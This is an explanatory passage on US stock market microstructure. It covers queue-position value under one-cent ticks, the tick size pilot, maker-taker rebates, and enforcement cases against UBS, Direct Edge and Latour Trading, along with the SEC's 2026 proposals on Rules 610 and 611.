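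When the midpoint rises by a cent, $10.01 becomes the best bid and a new queue starts there. The first maker to arrive gets a place worth 35 cents on 100 shares, and the fifth gets nothing. This gives traders another reason to pay for speed, even when there is no stale quote to trade against. The London estimates exclude these races because Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill counted a race only if someone was trying to trade against an existing order.

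Makers can also join the queue at a price before the market reaches it. A firm might post bids at $9.97 and $9.98 while the best bid is $10.00, so that it is already near the front if the price falls that far. It can cancel those bids if the price falls for a worrying reason. This probably explains some of the many orders from fast firms that never trade.

### Moallemi and Yuan's estimates

Ciamac Moallemi and Kai Yuan, of Columbia University, developed a fuller model in *A Model for Queue Position Valuation in a Limit Order Book*, a 2017 working paper. In their model, trades of random size arrive at random times, and larger trades are worse news for the maker. Small trades reach only the front of the line, so an order at the back trades mainly when the news is bad. Orders ahead of it may also cancel, which moves it up. The value of an order with *q* shares ahead of it has the form

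V(*q*) = α(*q*) · δ − β(*q*)

where α is the probability that the order trades, δ is what the maker earns on a trade before the price moves (half the spread in the example), and β is the expected loss from adverse selection. For the first place in the table, this is 0.90 × 0.5 − 0.10 × 1, or 0.35 cents.

Moallemi and Yuan divide the value of a queue position into a static and a dynamic component. The static component is what the order earns if it trades now, after adverse selection. The dynamic component is the value of the chance to move up the queue, such as the 0.28 cents that the second maker gets.

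The model's inputs came from market data, and its predictions were compared with simulated orders placed in records of individual orders. The predictions were accurate, and in some stocks with a large relative tick, the value of queue position was of the same order of magnitude as the spread. The simulations assume that one small extra order would not have changed anyone else's behavior. That is reasonable for 100 shares, but the value per share would not hold for a very large order, because the firm's own shares would then fill most of the queue.

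Removing time priority while keeping the tick does not solve the problem either. Some futures exchanges divide each incoming order among the waiting orders in proportion to their size. Jonathan Field and Jeremy Large studied four such markets in *Pro-Rata Matching and One-Tick Futures Markets* (2008). The spread was almost always one tick, and the amount on offer at the best price averaged roughly a hundred times the size of a typical market order. Traders posted far more than they wanted to trade to get a larger share, and they canceled more than 96 percent of what they offered. A batch auction that rations orders by size could produce the same behavior if the tick kept the price from adjusting.

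### Do larger ticks attract fast traders?

If the tick makes early places valuable, fast firms should do more market making where the tick is large relative to the price. Chen Yao and Mao Ye tested this in *Why Trading Speed Matters* (2018) using leveraged exchange-traded funds, which aim for a multiple of an index's daily return. When such a fund splits its shares two for one, the price halves and the relative tick size doubles, but the fund's investments stay the same. Yao and Ye compared funds that split or reverse-split their shares with funds that followed the same indexes and did neither. A larger relative tick increased the fraction of liquidity supplied by high-frequency traders but made the market less liquid overall.

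*Relative Tick Size and the Trading Environment*, a 2019 paper by Maureen O'Hara, Gideon Saar and Zhuo Zhong, used New York Stock Exchange order records to study ordinary stocks. Where the relative tick was larger, high-frequency market makers left orders in the book longer, traded more aggressively and earned higher profit margins. For everyone else, the effect depended on the stock's usual spread. A larger relative tick was associated with more shares on offer and more trading in stocks whose spread was typically one tick, but with less of both in stocks whose spread was usually several ticks.

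These results fit the table, in which a maker near the front of the queue has a good reason to stay there. They also suggest that the tick causes part of the speed race. Smaller ticks would shorten the queues but would not stop a fast firm from trading against a stale quote, and preventing races to stale quotes would still leave firms a reason to be fast in joining the queue.

The US also ran a large experiment in the opposite direction. In the Jobs Act of 2012, Congress asked the SEC to study how one-cent ticks affected small companies. Supporters of larger ticks hoped that higher market-making profits would encourage dealers to trade and promote these companies' shares. From October 2016 to September 2018, the tick size pilot raised the tick to five cents for about 1,200 small companies in three test groups, while a control group kept one-cent ticks. In the first test group, only quotes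 had to be in five-cent steps. In the second, most trades did too, and the third added limits on off-exchange trading at the displayed price.

Barbara Rindi and Ingrid Werner found in *U.S. Tick Size Pilot* that spreads widened and more shares became available at the best prices in stocks whose spreads had been below five cents. The queue model predicts this, since a higher profit per share attracts a longer line. But the minimum cost of trading 100 shares immediately, measured from the midpoint, rose from 50 cents to $2.50, unless the trader got a better price than the quote. In *The Price Effects of Liquidity Shocks* (2020), Rui Albuquerque, Shiyun Song and Chen Yao estimated that the share prices of affected companies with small spreads fell 1.75 to 3.2 percent relative to the control group. Exchanges went back to one-cent ticks when the pilot ended.

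Charles Lee and Edward Watts found in *Tick Size Tolls*, a 2021 study of the pilot, that algorithmic trading declined in stocks with the larger tick. This seems to contradict Yao and Ye, but researchers often infer algorithmic trading from the number of messages per trade, and a market maker that keeps its place in a long queue sends few messages. Yao and Ye warn that this ratio is a poor guide to how much market making fast firms do. The pilot's test groups were randomly chosen, so it is strong evidence on trading costs, but this measurement problem makes it weaker evidence on who gets to the front of the queue.

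### Legal ways around the line

Regulation NMS gives no time priority across exchanges, so a trader who would be fifth in line at $10.00 on one exchange may be second at the same price on another. The shortest line is not always the best, since brokers prefer some exchanges for their fees and a short line may move slowly. Some order types also keep an early timestamp when the exchange reprices them.

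A trader can also offer a price between two ticks, because Rule 612 restricts the prices of orders but allows trades at fractions of a cent. For instance, an exchange may accept a hidden order pegged to the midpoint. In the earlier example, such an order to buy would trade at $10.005, ahead of every displayed bid at $10.00. Its owner gives up the half cent a share that the makers in line hope to earn.

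Dealers that fill small investors' orders off the exchanges can improve the price by much less than a cent. If the best offer is $10.01, a dealer can fill an investor's market order to buy at $10.009, which saves the investor 10 cents on 100 shares. The makers who posted the $10.01 offer miss the trade, however long they have waited. National Law Review's *The SEC is Through with the Trade-Through Rule* (2026) lists this ability among the reasons trading has moved off exchanges, since participants on an exchange can trade only at posted quotes. It adds that dealers use the exchange quotes as reference prices, which means they rely on quotes from the makers who lose the trades.

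This helps the investor in the individual trade. But small investors rarely know more than the market, so makers on exchanges are left with a larger fraction of informed takers and a higher break-even spread, as may have happened with Europe's periodic auctions. In a stock whose break-even spread is well below a cent, the displayed spread may stay the same, and the queue would get shorter instead.

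### UBS's sub-penny orders

The Swiss bank UBS offered some customers a more direct way to get ahead of the queue in its US dark pool, an order type called PrimaryPegPlus. In January 2015 the SEC announced a settlement over it with the bank's subsidiary UBS Securities. According to the SEC's order, PrimaryPegPlus let customers place orders priced in increments of less than one cent, which Rule 612 barred the pool from accepting. UBS promoted it almost exclusively to market makers and high-frequency trading firms and did not properly disclose it to all the pool's users.

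Suppose one of the pool's ordinary customers bids $10.00 for 100 shares, and a fast firm later uses the special order type to bid $10.001. A seller who would accept $10.00 then arrives. The fast firm buys the shares for 10 cents more than the customer would have paid, and the customer, who bid first, gets nothing. If the table's values for first and fifth place apply here, the firm pays 0.1 cents a share to gain about 0.35 cents.

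The SEC also found that UBS did not tell all users about a feature that kept selected orders from trading with market makers and high-frequency firms until about 30 months after launching it. Only orders that came through UBS's own trading algorithms could use the feature. UBS paid more than $14.4 million, including a $12 million penalty that was then the SEC's largest against an alternative trading system, the legal category that includes dark pools. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

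PrimaryPegPlus is not an unintended strategy in the sense used here, because the SEC had anticipated and banned orders priced in fractions of a cent. People at UBS designed and marketed the order type, so no program had to discover it. A dealer who fills an investor's order at $10.009 gets ahead of waiting makers in much the same way, but the rule permits this because nobody posted an order at that price.

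### Half-cent ticks postponed until November 2027

In December 2022 the SEC proposed new ticks of one-tenth, two-tenths and one-half of a cent. Some commenters thought that the plan was too complicated and that the smallest tick might make it too cheap to step ahead of waiting orders, according to Katten's *SEC Revises Tick Size, Access Fees and Round Lot Definition*. The SEC adopted only the half-cent tick in September 2024, and it will measure each stock's average spread over set periods to decide which stocks qualify.

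Suppose the spread in the earlier queue example falls to half a cent, while the probabilities and the one-cent price changes stay the same. A maker then earns 0.25 cents a share from a small seller and loses 0.75 cents a share to a large one.

| | One-cent spread | Half-cent spread |
|---|---|---|
| Value of first place, per share | 0.35 cents | 0.125 cents |
| Value of second place, per share | 0.23 cents | 0.025 cents |
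| Orders in line | 4 | 2 |
| Cost to a taker, from the midpoint, per share | 0.5 cents | 0.25 cents |

Being first is worth about a third as much, and small takers pay half as much. But only half as many shares are available at the best price, so a large order may have to trade at several prices. These changes are consistent with the pilot, which widened the tick and found the opposite effects, but their sizes depend on the invented probabilities.

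Several parties, including the exchange group Cboe, challenged the 2024 amendments in court, and the SEC suspended the new ticks in December 2024 while the case continued. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in October 2025, and the SEC then gave the industry until the first business day of November 2026 to comply. On June 11, 2026, the day it proposed to repeal Rule 611, the SEC moved the deadline to November 1, 2027.

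The SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) gives the industry's workload as the reason for the delay. Firms are already preparing for trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, and for new reports on how well they fill orders. SIFMA, the trade association, warned that firms would have to update their trading, billing and reporting systems at the same time, often with the same staff. The stock exchange MEMX had asked for a narrower delay that covered some of the new fee caps but let the half-cent ticks start in 2026. It said its own analysis showed that the new ticks would reduce spreads and improve results for investors (Federal Register, 2026). The SEC has not taken a position on that request.

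The rule may change before it takes effect. SEC chairman Paul Atkins has told staff to prioritize a review of tick sizes and fee caps (Reg Compliance Watch, *SEC Chair Atkins directs staff to prioritize a review of fee caps*). In a speech published in April, Jamie Selway, who runs the SEC's trading division, asked for comments on which stocks should have half-cent quotes (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Trading and Markets Chief Speaks to Securities Traders Association*, 2026). By October he said staff would make their recommendations on ticks at the same time as any change to Rule 611, Gayed reports.

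## Maker-taker fees and trading for the rebate

The one-cent tick limits the prices that traders can quote, but on many US exchanges, fees and rebates make the price they actually pay or receive differ from the quote. Under maker-taker fees, the exchange charges the taker and passes most of the fee to the maker as a rebate. These amounts are a fraction of a cent per share, but they matter because a market maker's usual profit is also that small.

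### What each side of a trade pays

Suppose an exchange charges takers 30 cents per 100 shares, the most Regulation NMS allows, and pays makers a rebate of 28 cents. (These numbers are invented, but the 2-cent margin matches the average Budish, Lee and Shim reported for 2015.) A taker buys 100 shares offered at $10.01.

| | Quoted price | Fee or rebate | Total | Per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taker pays | $1,001.00 | +$0.30 | $1,001.30 | $10.0130 |
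| Maker receives | $1,001.00 | +$0.28 | $1,001.28 | $10.0128 |
| Exchange keeps | | | $0.02 | $0.0002 |

If the best bid is $10.00, a taker who sells receives $9.997 a share after a 0.3-cent fee. The quoted spread is one cent, but a taker who buys and immediately sells loses 1.6 cents a share after paying the fee twice. The SEC adopted the one-cent minimum price increment in 2005 to make prices more transparent, but the fees make them less transparent.

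### Buying and selling at the same price

Rebates let a firm profit even when it buys and sells at the same quoted price. For example, a firm bids $10.00 for 100 shares, and a taker sells them to it. The best offer then drops to $10.00, and the firm posts its shares at that price and sells them to another taker. It gains nothing on the price but collects two rebates totaling 56 cents.

The firm risks adverse selection because the price may keep falling after it buys. If it has to lower its offer to $9.99, it loses $1.00 on the price, or 44 cents after rebates. If it instead sells to a bid of $9.98, it pays the taker's fee and loses $2.02 in total. The firm breaks even by reselling at $10.00 in 44 percent of cases if its failed trades usually lose 44 cents, and in 78 percent if they usually lose $2.02. Without rebates, it could not make up these losses, because reselling at $10.00 would earn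 nothing.

This strategy probably does not count as unintended, because the exchange pays for posted orders and the firm posts two of them. A program was also not needed to discover it, since anyone could work out the profit from the exchange's fee schedule.

### Longer lines

In its proposal for Regulation NMS (Federal Register, 2004), the SEC explained that Nasdaq and most electronic communications networks (ECNs), private systems that competed with it, used rebates to attract limit orders that would wait in the book. Only an ECN's subscribers could post orders there, so outsiders who traded against those orders paid a fee that subsidized the subscribers. An ECN that charged takers more could pay makers more, so competition for posted orders gave ECNs a reason to keep fees high.

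In the queue example from the discussion of ticks, a maker earned half a cent a share from a small seller and lost half a cent a share to a large one. A rebate of 0.28 cents a share raises the gain to 0.78 cents and cuts the loss to 0.22 cents, which gives makers more reason to join the queue.

| | No fee or rebate | 10-cent fee, 8-cent rebate | 30-cent fee, 28-cent rebate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of first place, per share | 0.35 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.60 cents |
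| Orders in line | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Taker's cost from the midpoint, per share | 0.5 cents | 0.6 cents | 0.8 cents |

The larger rebate more than doubles the number of shares at the best price, and the last five orders are there only because of the rebate. The extra shares help someone who wants to trade 900 shares at once, but a person trading 100 shares pays 0.3 cents a share more without benefiting. First place in the queue is also worth more, so firms have more reason to race for it.

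### Whether the fees cancel out

Some economists argue that fees and rebates only shift the quoted price. If a market had no minimum tick and makers needed to receive $10.01 to sell a share, a rebate of 28 cents per 100 shares would let them offer it at $10.0072, and competition would force them to. After the fee, the taker would pay $10.0102, which is 0.02 cents more than the maker receives, and the exchange would keep the difference.

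With a one-cent tick, nobody can offer at $10.0072, so the result depends on rounding. Without a rebate, makers who need $10.0125 would have to quote $10.02. With it, they can quote $10.01 and receive $10.0128, and the taker pays $10.013 including the fee, which is still less than $10.02. But if makers need $10.015, the rebate is too small to lower the quote from $10.02, and the taker pays $10.023. A rebate of 0.28 cents should lower the offer by a full cent in about 28 percent of cases, so the argument is about right on average in stocks with wide spreads.

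It fails in stocks whose spread is already one cent, because a lower offer would meet the bid. In these stocks, makers keep the rebate and the queue gets longer, as in the table. The stocks the SEC expected to qualify for a half-cent tick make up two-thirds of US share volume, so the exception probably covers much of the market.

### Exchanges that pay the taker

An inverted exchange charges the maker and pays the taker. If it pays takers 18 cents per 100 shares, a taker who buys at a quoted $10.01 pays $10.0082 a share, almost half a cent less than on the exchange with the 30-cent fee. Takers therefore have a reason to go to inverted exchanges first when the quotes are equal, as the trade publication Markets Media points out.

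On an inverted exchange, the maker pays a fee for a better place in line. In the queue example, if the fee is 20 cents, first place on the inverted exchange is worth 0.17 cents a share, while sixth place on the exchange with the 28-cent rebate is worth 0.12 cents. A maker who would be sixth or later on the rebate exchange therefore does better by being first on the inverted one. The real advantage is probably larger, because the example ignores that takers go to the inverted exchange first.

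A maker that bids $10.00 on the inverted exchange pays $10.002 including the fee, so it effectively outbids makers on other exchanges by a fraction of a cent, much as UBS's customers did with their $10.001 orders. Rule 612 prohibits prices in fractions of a cent, but it does not prohibit fees of that size.

An exchange cannot pay both sides of a trade. A company that owns two exchanges can offer rebates to makers on one and to takers on the other, and the second exchange gives makers another queue in which they can be first. Rule 611 makes a second exchange easier to sustain, and quotes also earn exchanges money directly. Gayed reports that exchanges received more than $300 million in 2024 from selling the combined public data feed, and that the formula for dividing this income allocates half for quoting and half for trading. Critics say the quoting half subsidizes exchanges with few trades.

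### Brokers who send orders to the highest rebate

Brokers for small investors commonly charge a flat commission or none. They pay the exchange's fees themselves and keep the rebates. A broker can therefore earn more by sending a customer's limit order to the exchange with the highest rebate, which may also have the longest line of orders waiting to trade.

Battalio, Corwin and Jennings (2016), in *Can Brokers Have It All?*, identified retail brokers that seemed to route orders for the rebate, selling their customers' market orders and sending the limit orders to exchanges that paid large rebates. They then tested whether limit orders did worse where fees and rebates were higher, using private records of limit orders and a broad sample of trades from TAQ, a database of US trades and quotes. In both, limit orders were less likely to trade and lost more to adverse selection where rebates were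 higher. The paper concludes that routing for the largest rebate does not give customers the best execution of their limit orders.

The queue example gives a rough idea of how much could be at stake. The table compares two places for a customer's order to buy 100 shares, assuming the broker keeps any rebate and pays any fee.

| | Ninth in line, 28-cent rebate | First in line, inverted exchange |
|---|---|---|
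| Chance of trading | 57% | 90% |
| Share of trades just before the price falls | 76% | 11% |
| Average value to the customer | −15 cents | +35 cents |
| Average payment to the broker | +16 cents | −18 cents |

A broker who chooses the high rebate gains 34 cents and costs the customer 50 cents. These are extreme cases, since an order may not be last in the queue on one exchange or first on the other.

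Rebates may help brokers pay for low commissions, but in the table, the customer would be 16 cents worse off even if the broker refunded its whole gain. Studies of execution quality usually leave out the effect of rebates on commissions because, as Markets Media notes, brokers receive the rebates and absorb the fees. The SEC planned a pilot program with lower fees, partly to study the conflict of interest between brokers and customers, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2020.

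Sending customers' orders to the back of the longest line is more plausibly an unintended strategy than trading for the rebate, since exchanges offered rebates to attract orders. The conflict of interest arises because brokers decide where their customers' orders go, and here too software only carried out a choice that people made.

### Locking a quote to collect the rebate

The SEC's 2004 proposal also records an allegation that some ECNs had programmed their systems to lock other traders' quotes automatically. Critics believed the purpose was to make the other side the taker and collect the rebate. The SEC cited a January 2004 trade-press article and did not say it had confirmed the claim.

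The trick would have worked like this when a dealer offered shares at $10.01 and an ECN had an order to buy at that price. The ECN could send the order to the dealer, who was not allowed to charge an access fee, and the buyer would pay exactly $10.01. Instead, the ECN posts a bid of $10.01, which locks the market because it equals the dealer's offer. Some dealers had programmed their systems to stop trading automatically while the market was locked. To restart its system, the dealer sells to the ECN's bid and pays the fee. With a fee of 30 cents and a rebate of 28 cents per 100 shares, the dealer receives $10.007 a share, and the buying side pays $10.0072.

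The existing rules prohibited locking quotes within Nasdaq's own systems but not between markets. In 2005 the SEC banned locked markets and limited fees to weaken the incentive to lock them. If the critics were right, the ECNs were exploiting a precaution that dealers had built into their programs. But the critics alleged that people had programmed the systems to do this, so the case is not evidence that software can find such a trick by itself.

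### The fee cap after 2024

In 2004 the SEC considered banning access fees but decided against it because many ECNs depended on them. It also rejected including the fees in displayed quotes, because that would have required quotes in fractions of a cent. Rounding to whole cents would have been misleading, because a $50.00 bid with a fee of 30 cents per 100 shares would have appeared as $49.99, which is 0.7 cents below what a seller would receive. The SEC instead proposed a cap of 10 cents per 100 shares, but the rule it adopted in 2005 allowed 30 cents.

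In September 2024 the SEC voted unanimously to reduce the cap to 10 cents, as it had first proposed 20 years earlier. For stocks priced below $1, the new cap is 0.1 percent of the price. The SEC also required exchanges to make every fee and rebate knowable at the time of the trade, which rules out rebates that depend on how much a firm trades later that month.

The cap of 30 cents per 100 shares still applies because the SEC has postponed the 10-cent cap, along with half-cent ticks, until November 1, 2027. The lower cap should reduce trading for the rebate. With an 8-cent rebate, a firm that loses one cent a share before rebates on its bad trades would need to resell at its purchase price 84 percent of the time to break even, compared with 44 percent now.

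The stock exchange MEMX (2026) wants to keep the 30-cent cap for stocks with a one-cent tick and allow 15 cents for those with a half-cent tick, so the maximum fee would stay at 30 percent of the tick. MEMX's *Road to Implementation* describes a half-cent tick in fewer stocks, with a 15-cent cap, as the apparent industry consensus. MEMX would collect these fees, so it has a financial interest in the caps. Nasdaq, NYSE and Cboe supported a broader delay of the new caps and ticks.

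The SEC may also decide that it no longer needs a fee cap if it repeals Rule 611, because brokers would then be freer to avoid an expensive exchange, according to SIFMA's *Supplemental Request for Immediate Extension of Tick Size and Access Fee Compliance*. But brokers would still have a duty to seek good prices for their customers, so an exchange with the best quote might keep some power to charge more.

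SEC staff plan to make recommendations on the fee cap and tick sizes at the same time as any change to Rule 611, so the SEC could replace the 10-cent cap before it takes effect. Gayed reports that Jamie Selway, the SEC's trading director, also expects changes to the formula for sharing data revenue by the end of 2027.

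## Direct Edge's Hide Not Slide order and the ban on locked markets

The SEC banned locked markets in 2005 partly to stop traders from locking each other's quotes for the rebate. The ban left each exchange to decide how to handle a buy order that arrived at the same price as another exchange's offer. Direct Edge, a company that ran two US exchanges, had several methods, including one called Hide Not Slide that could put its users ahead of traders who had bid the same price earlier. From 2010 to late 2014, the rules the two exchanges had filed with the SEC did not describe Hide Not Slide.

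### Why the SEC adopted the two rules

Rule 611 stops an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange displays. The SEC intended the rule to encourage people to post limit orders, reasoning that an order other markets cannot bypass is likely to trade sooner. The agency also wanted to assure small investors, who in 2005 had little means of checking, that their orders got the best displayed price. Two commissioners dissented from Regulation NMS, and one of them, Paul Atkins, now chairs the SEC.

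Rule 610(e), which was 610(d) at the time of the Direct Edge case, covers both locked markets and crossed ones, in which the best bid on one exchange is higher than the best offer on another. The SEC thought both had become more common for several reasons. Markets were poorly connected, so a buyer and a seller could quote the same price on two markets without trading. Some markets relied on human traders, who updated their quotes slowly. Fees also gave people a reason to post a bid and wait for a rebate instead of buying at once. The SEC thought the first trader to display a price should get the trade, because this would encourage others to post quotes.

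The ban applies only to displayed prices. Exchanges must have rules requiring their members to reasonably avoid displaying a bid that equals another exchange's offer. A hidden bid can equal that offer because its price is not displayed.

### Two traders who bid $10.01

Suppose the best bid in a stock is $10.00, and the only offer at $10.01 is on another exchange. A trader, S, sends Direct Edge an order to buy 100 shares at $10.01. S could buy from the other exchange immediately but would pay the taker's fee. It expects the offer to disappear soon and wants an early place in the line of buy orders that will form at $10.01, so it tells Direct Edge not to send the order elsewhere.

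Direct Edge may not display a bid of $10.01 yet. Under plain price sliding, it displays and ranks S's bid at $10.00, so S cannot buy at any higher price. Five milliseconds later, H sends the same order but marks it Hide Not Slide. The exchange also displays H's bid at $10.00, but ranks it at $10.01 as a hidden order.

| Event | S, with plain price sliding | H, with Hide Not Slide |
|---|---|---|
| S's order arrives | Displayed and ranked at $10.00 | Not yet sent |
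| H's order arrives 5 milliseconds later | No change | Displayed at $10.00, ranked at $10.01 |
| The other exchange's offer disappears | Moves to $10.01 with a new timestamp | Displayed at $10.01 with its original timestamp |
| Place in line at $10.01 | Second | First |

S bid $10.01 before H did but ends up behind H in line. S can fall further back if another trader bids $10.01 before the exchange moves S's order. If somebody has just offered shares at $10.01 when S's order moves up, S may pay the taker's fee it was trying to avoid. Using the earlier invented values for places in line, H's 100 shares are worth 35 cents and S's are worth 23 cents.

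H can also trade while the other offer still stands. If someone sends Direct Edge a market order to sell 100 shares, H buys them at $10.01, and the seller gets a cent more than the displayed bid. This benefit to sellers is the best argument for the order type. H was willing to pay $10.01 from the start, and only the ban prevented it from displaying that price. But the same is true of S, and S would have been first if it had used Hide Not Slide. So it mattered a great deal who knew about the order type and how it worked.

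### A trading firm's request

The SEC's settlement document, *In the Matter of EDGA Exchange, Inc., and EDGX Exchange, Inc.* (2015), describes how the order type came about. In late 2008 a high-frequency firm, which the SEC calls Trading Firm A, complained to Direct Edge that price sliding made it lose its place in line. The firm's strategy was to earn spreads and rebates, and it needed to be fairly sure of trading at the prices it intended. It asked for an order that would hide at the original price and keep its timestamp. The firm said that other trading venues already had something similar, and that with the new order type it would probably send Direct Edge 12 to 15 million orders a day, up from 4 to 5 million.

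Direct Edge introduced Hide Not Slide in May 2009, when its two platforms were still ECNs. At first it was fairly open about the order type. It emailed its subscribers a notice and posted it on its website, explaining that without Hide Not Slide, orders would lose priority because they received a new timestamp. The notice soon became outdated.

Direct Edge was then building a new trading system with hidden orders that could trade only at the midpoint between the best bid and offer. To accommodate these, it decided that EDGX, the larger of its two platforms, would rank Hide Not Slide orders at the midpoint, or $10.005 in the example. It also planned to let midpoint orders trade first. When it asked Firm A and another high-frequency firm, Firm B, for their views, both objected. They wanted to know exactly where their orders ranked, and they argued that Hide Not Slide orders deserved priority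 because they were displayed and had higher limit prices. Direct Edge kept the midpoint ranking but gave Hide Not Slide orders priority over midpoint orders.

Post-only orders normally trade only as makers, so that their owners collect the rebate. Firm B was also happy to pay the taker's fee if a better price made up for the lost rebate, and Direct Edge changed the order type to allow this. The change benefited Direct Edge too, because when a Hide Not Slide order met a midpoint order, the exchange could charge both sides the taker's fee instead of paying one of them a rebate, as it normally would.

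### Three order types and one filed rule

A US exchange must file its rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and often has to approve them. When Direct Edge's platforms became registered exchanges in July 2010, their filed rules described a single "displayed price sliding process." But the exchanges offered three order types, and Hide Not Slide worked differently on each exchange. The table shows what happens to the order to buy at $10.01, which every version initially displays at $10.00.

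| Version | Can trade at first at | When the other offer disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Process in the filed rules | $10.01 | Displayed at $10.01, new timestamp |
| Single Re-Price | $10.00 | Stays at $10.00 |
| Price Adjust (plain price sliding) | $10.00 | Moves to $10.01, new timestamp |
| Hide Not Slide on EDGA | $10.01 | Displayed at $10.01, usually with its original timestamp |
| Hide Not Slide on EDGX | $10.005, and in some cases up to $10.01 | Displayed at $10.01, new timestamp, but ahead of nearly all other orders |

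None of the order types matched the filed rules. A trader who read the rules would have expected its order to trade at $10.01 while the other offer stood and to lose its timestamp later. Price Adjust gave traders less than the rules described, and Hide Not Slide gave them more.

The exchanges also published technical specifications for programmers, which wrongly said that Hide Not Slide orders on EDGX ranked at $10.01. Firms A and B had the full explanation because they had helped to shape the order type. A third high-frequency firm and some traders who asked questions also received details. Direct Edge never sent a corrected notice to everyone.

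ThinkAdvisor (2015) reported that most people who used plain price sliding did so because it was the default. That is roughly right, but the SEC describes a default that changed several times. It was Price Adjust until July 2010, when Direct Edge switched both its exchanges, EDGA and EDGX, to Hide Not Slide. In October 2010 it switched both back, and a month later it returned EDGA to Hide Not Slide. Before the October change, Direct Edge noted internally that it could lose substantial revenue if the main high-frequency firms forgot to mark their orders for Hide Not Slide, and it contacted those firms to remind them. Traders on EDGX who had never heard of Hide Not Slide lost its advantages, probably without noticing.

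The order type also let a later seller trade before an earlier one at the same price, which breaks price-time priority. Suppose D was already offering shares at $10.01 on EDGX when H's post-only Hide Not Slide order arrived. H's order could not trade with D's offer, because it would have been the taker, so EDGX put it in the book. If E then sent an order to sell at $10.01, it traded with H immediately, although D had offered the same price first. After some members complained, Direct Edge changed the order type in September 2010 so that an order like H's could no longer trade at $10.01 while EDGX displayed an offer there. The effect looks like an accident, since the post-only and Hide Not Slide instructions each made sense separately and the SEC does not suggest that anybody planned the combination.

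### The $14 million settlement

In January 2015 the two exchanges agreed to pay $14 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2015) said the penalty was its largest against a stock exchange and that the case was its first to focus mainly on order types. It also ordered the exchanges, by then part of BATS Global Markets, to adopt procedures for recording who asked for each new order type and why, and for giving all members the same information about it.

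The exchanges' violation was running order types that their filed rules did not describe. The SEC did not find Hide Not Slide itself illegal. Direct Edge began sending draft corrections to the SEC's staff in July 2011 and filed formal ones in the summer of 2014. The SEC approved the corrected rules that fall. They included Hide Not Slide and Price Adjust but removed Single Re-Price.

Haim Bodek, who had run a small trading firm called Trading Machines, did much to make the matter public. He complained to the SEC about such order types, and *The Wall Street Journal* published his story in 2012. The SEC's settlement documents do not mention him or name the trading firms that Direct Edge consulted.

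Hide Not Slide was a plausible example of an unintended strategy when Direct Edge introduced it. In 2005 the SEC wanted to reward the first trader to display a price, but this order type rewards a trader for a price that trader has not displayed. It has been harder to call the strategy unintended since the SEC approved the order type in 2014. People at Firm A explained in detail what they wanted and Direct Edge built it, so it was not discovered by a program.

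### Sweep orders and Latour's mistakes

A trader can use an intermarket sweep order to legally display a bid that appears to lock the market. Suppose two other exchanges each offer 100 shares at $10.01. The trader sends each of them a sweep order for all 100 shares and simultaneously sends EDGX a third sweep order, marked post-only, to bid $10.01. EDGX's data may still show the two old offers, but EDGX displays the bid at once because the trader has promised to remove them. The trader's bid is then first in line at $10.01, ahead even of H's Hide Not Slide order.

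An exchange that receives a sweep order relies on the sender's promise, so compliance depends on the sender's software. Latour Trading, a high-frequency firm that traded only with its own money, sent more than a billion sweep orders between October 2010 and April 2015. It used them to hedge quickly and to post bids and offers that earned rebates. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Latour Trading LLC* (2015), about 12.6 million of its sweep orders up to August 2014 broke the rules. They caused about 1.1 million trades at worse prices than another exchange displayed, and 1.7 million locked or crossed markets.

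About 9.3 million of the bad orders came from one software change. Latour was not a member of three small exchanges, so it sent its sweep orders for them through BATS, with instructions to forward them. In 2011 a programmer at Latour's parent company, Tower Research, removed code he considered inefficient, not realizing that Latour's new message format depended on it. The orders then reached BATS without a destination, and BATS filled or canceled them itself. The quotes on the small exchanges stayed in place while Latour's other sweep orders traded at worse prices elsewhere.

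The program Latour used to check its trading afterward examined the orders Latour meant to send, not the ones it actually sent. The mistake lasted 15 months, until FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, asked about some of the trades. Latour then fixed the code within hours.

Another 3 million or so bad orders came from an assumption about slow data. Suppose Latour bought 100 shares on an exchange that displayed an offer of 100 at $10.01, and the exchange's data feed still listed the offer afterward. Usually the feed was late, so Latour's program ignored the offer until an update arrived. But if Latour had bought from a hidden offer at $10.005, the displayed offer was still there and no update was coming. Latour had set a one-second limit on ignoring an offer, but the program checked the limit only when an update arrived, so the limit didn't work when no update came.

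Latour paid about $8.1 million in total, giving up about $2.8 million in trading profits and rebates and paying the rest as interest and a $5 million penalty. The profits and rebates came to about 22 cents per bad order. This is the only case so far where a program profitably broke a rule without anybody at the firm intending it. It is weak evidence about automated optimizers, because the program did not select the fault for being profitable. A system that tested many versions of its code and kept the most profitable one might have kept this fault, which is a reason to check the orders such systems actually send.

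### The proposal to drop both rules

In June 2026, the SEC proposed repealing both rules and summarized the proposal in the fact sheet *Regulation NMS Reforms* (2026). In the proposal, it blames the locked-market rule for many of the order types that change their own prices, and objects that these orders hide what traders are willing to pay. In the example, S and H would both pay $10.01, but the public sees two bids of $10.00. Without the ban, the exchange could display both at $10.01 in the order they arrived, and neither trader would need Hide Not Slide.

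A representative of the trading firm Optiver told the SEC that his firm uses about 50 complex order types, many of them related to the ban. Cboe, which now owns EDGA and EDGX through its purchase of BATS, also wants the SEC to allow locked markets. One of its executives said that, because of the ban, exchanges currently need order types that hide or slide.

The SEC also argues that locked markets are now rare and brief. Nasdaq analysts Phil Mackintosh and Eugenio Piazza calculated that the average S&P 500 stock is locked for about 2.5 seconds a day and crossed for 4.2 milliseconds. SEC staff found that a sample of high-priced stocks was locked for 0.3 percent of the trading day, or about 70 seconds, and crossed for the same share. Delays in the public feed may explain the large gap between these estimates. The feed combines quotes from data centers at different distances, so a new bid from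 one can arrive before the news that an offer at another is gone. The SEC thinks that most apparent locks come from such delays.

These figures come from a market where the ban applies, so they do not show how often markets would lock without it. The SEC says that locked and crossed markets would still be rare, because traders would quickly take the profit. This seems right for crossed markets. If one exchange offers shares at $10.00 and another bids $10.01, a trader who takes both makes a cent a share, or 0.4 cents after two fees of 0.3 cents. In a locked market, a trader who buys and sells at $10.00 makes no profit and loses the fees.

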